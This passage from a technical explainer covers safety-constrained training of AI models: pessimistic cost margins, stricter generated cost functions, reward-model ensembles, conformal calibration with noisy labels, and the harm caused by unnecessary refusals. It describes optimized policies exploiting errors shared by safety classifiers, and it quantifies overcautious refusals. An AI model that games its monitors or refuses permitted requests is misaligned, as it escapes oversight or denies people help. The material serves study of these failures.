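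$$\text{pessimistic cost}=\text{cost}+\text{constant}\times\text{model uncertainty}.$$

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose a warehouse robot has a budget of 10 and has used 4. In a familiar aisle, its predicted future cost is 3 and the uncertainty penalty is 2, so the total is 9 and the robot continues. In an unfamiliar aisle with the same predicted cost, the penalty might be 4, so the total would be 11 and the robot would switch to the cautious policy.

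Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes reliable uncertainty estimates everywhere, known limits on how abruptly the robot's behaviour and costs can change, and a safe starting policy. As the robot gathers data, the penalty shrinks and the cautious policy takes over less often, so the loss of performance is temporary. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward over five training runs and met the constraint throughout.

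This margin covers uncertainty about how the robot moves, not errors in human labels. A chatbot would also need a safe fallback, and refusing every doubtful question may not be safe.

### A cautious cost without recorded violations

Sometimes a developer has to be cautious because the data contain no examples of harm. A company that stops its robot before every collision will have recordings of near misses but not of crashes. Some of the recorded states labeled safe may already be past the point where the robot could have stopped by itself.

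*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with a method called PROCO. A language model reads a description of the safety rule and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule, so it also penalizes states close to the unsafe ones. The developer checks that the function flags all of up to 100 recorded violations and that the share of safe data it flags falls within a chosen range. If it fails either check, the language model gets the results and tries again. A learned model of the robot's movements then simulates what could happen after each recorded state, which produces artificial violations for training.

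Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated tasks with no violations in the main training data. A reward of 0 corresponds to the worst run in the recordings and 1 to the best:

| Algorithm | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Average reward without | Average reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
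| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The lost reward overstates how much caution hurts performance, because the original algorithms got much of their reward while violating the constraints. Another experiment with FISOR gives a fairer comparison. When the training data included the full set of recorded violations, adding PROCO still made the policies safer but lowered their reward somewhat. When the data included few violations, FISOR with PROCO was much safer than FISOR alone.

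Safety was poor when the language model wrote a cost function no stricter than the rule, and also when Xue and colleagues skipped the checks. PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when a version of FISOR trained on many violations classified it as unsafe. These results depend on a rule that somebody can write down, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. If a medical assistant's guidelines omitted drug interactions, applying them more strictly would not fill that gap.

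### Ensembles and shared mistakes

Taking the highest cost in an ensemble fails when all the models make the same mistake. Suppose three classifiers each miss 10% of harmful answers and flag 1% of harmless ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of harmful answers, so $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.2% to 0.002%. If all three miss the same 8% of harmful answers, $\varepsilon$ falls only to 0.16%, and the budget runs out when $M$ is about 6 instead of 5. In either case, the false alarm rate would triple to about 3% if false alarms are independent.

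Early experiments with reward models were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) flipped 25% of the labels in a set of comparisons, then trained five reward models on it with different random seeds. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. They then ranked up to 12,500 answers and picked the top one. Ranking by the average of the five scores eventually made the chosen answers worse, but ranking by the lowest score, which corresponds to the highest cost, did not. The ensembles improved the final score by up to about 75% over single models. In reinforcement learning, the ensemble also needed a small KL penalty to keep answers from getting worse, but a single model needed one 20 times as large.

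Random flips are a favourable test for an ensemble because they contain no pattern for all five models to learn. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences instead. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members had separate pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. But policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality. Taking the lowest score worked less well than the other ways of combining scores.

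Eisenstein and colleagues also had to adjust how they trained the models, because training on comparisons leaves each model's zero point arbitrary. An ensemble of cost models has the same problem. If one model's scores are all 3 points higher than the others', it will nearly always give the highest cost, and the other models will have almost no effect.

Later work measured how much independent information a group of models provides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, the number of effective votes is

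$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\phi}.$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The task was unrelated to safety, but if safety classifiers shared mistakes to this extent, taking the highest of nine costs would still miss many harmful answers.

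Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal these mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an ensemble's own scores can't identify an error that all its members share. If every cost model scores an overdose answer 2 points too low, the scores match those that accurate models would give an answer 2 points safer. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as a pharmacist's verdict. The models are also likely to share errors on the unfamiliar answers that optimization produces. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that all members may err in the same way on outputs unlike their training data.

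Larger ensembles don't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the performance from training on its average reward approaches the performance from training on the average of all reward models of that kind. Averaging removes errors peculiar to one model but leaves the full bias that the models share.

Ensembles are still useful against errors that differ between models. When Afrin and Shihab used five judges to pick the best of 32 solutions to school maths problems, the ensemble picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. Using the judges' lowest score was not clearly better than using their average score.

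For a safety constraint, the source of each model's labels probably matters more than the number of models. Five classifiers trained on the same raters' labels would all miss the St John's wort answer. A sixth trained on pharmacists' labels could catch it, because under the highest-cost rule a single high score is enough to flag the answer.

### Calibration with wrong labels

*Conformal risk control* chooses the cut-off from held-out labelled answers so that the expected share of missed violations stays below a chosen level $\alpha$. If the cut-off misses $k$ violations among $n$ held-out answers, the condition is

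$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next answer also being a missed violation. With 10,000 answers and $\alpha=0.1\%$, the developer lowers the cut-off until it misses at most nine violations. This version requires that lowering the cut-off never increases the number of misses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that can go up as well as down.

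The guarantee assumes that new answers come from the same source as the held-out ones. Training breaks that assumption, and the expected share of missed violations can then rise to $M\alpha$. Calibration therefore reduces $\varepsilon$ but doesn't remove the need to limit $M$.

The guarantee also applies to the recorded labels, not to actual harm. Random flips mostly make the cut-off too strict, because harmless answers with wrong labels look like missed violations. With a flip rate of 5%, the developer could leave only about 180 of the 10,000 answers unflagged before finding more than nine apparent misses, so the classifier would have to flag 98% of all answers. If each label were the majority vote of three independent raters, it would still have to flag about 88%.

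Experiments with artificial label noise show the same effect:

- *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested systems that answer science questions only when they are confident enough. Flipping 10% of the calibration labels cut the share of questions answered from 85% to 8.5%. With 1% flipped, it fell by only 1.9 percentage points.
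- In *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, random flips of up to 15% raised the abstention rate from 25% to 77%.
- *SCOPE* (2026) calibrates language models that judge which of two answers is better. With 20% of labels flipped, many of the judges accepted almost no comparisons.

In all three papers, the measured risk didn't exceed its target at the highest noise level. The papers present this as a desirable way to fail, and it is for random errors, but one-sided errors can have the opposite effect. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that systematic bias in the labels could make the cut-off too permissive. For example, if raters approve half of the violations that the classifier misses, a cut-off with nine recorded misses really has about 18.

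A developer who knows the flip rate can correct the cut-off, as *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows for a related method. But this correction is as sensitive to the assumed flip rate as the earlier ones, so it may be simpler to have experts recheck the apparent misses. Rechecking would remove most of the unnecessary caution, though it wouldn't find violations that the raters had approved.

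### People harmed by caution

Refusals can harm people too. Suppose the assistant refuses whenever the classifier would flag its answer, and that 0.5% of unnecessary refusals harm someone, the same rate as for the style that refused every question. For 10,000 answers from the reference policy, the cut-offs in the earlier table would then have these effects:

| Change in harmful answers caught | Harmful answers prevented | Extra harmless answers refused | People harmed by those refusals |
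|---|---|---|---|
| From 90% to 95% | 10 | 145 | 0.7 |
| From 95% to 99% | 8 | 737 | 3.7 |
| From 99% to 99.9% | 1.8 | 1,983 | 9.9 |

If all harms count equally, the last change harms more than five people for each one it protects. The change would still be scored as an improvement under a budget that counts only harmful answers.

False alarms can be common. In the 2025 test of cost models described earlier, most of the answers that Safe RLHF's cost model flagged were safe, so tightening the limit on that model would mostly have discouraged safe answers.

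The calculation changes if optimization makes missed violations more common. If each became 20 times as likely, moving from 99% to 99.9% would prevent 36 harmful answers instead of 1.8, which would outweigh the harm refusals cause to about ten people. A cut-off chosen on the reference policy's answers can therefore be too strict before training and too lenient afterwards.

The developer could also reduce the harm from false alarms by having the assistant ask a follow-up question or pass the conversation to a pharmacist instead of refusing. At the 99% cut-off, this would apply to about 12% of the reference policy's answers. That is expensive, but each pharmacist's verdict would also provide a trustworthy label for the next version of the classifier.
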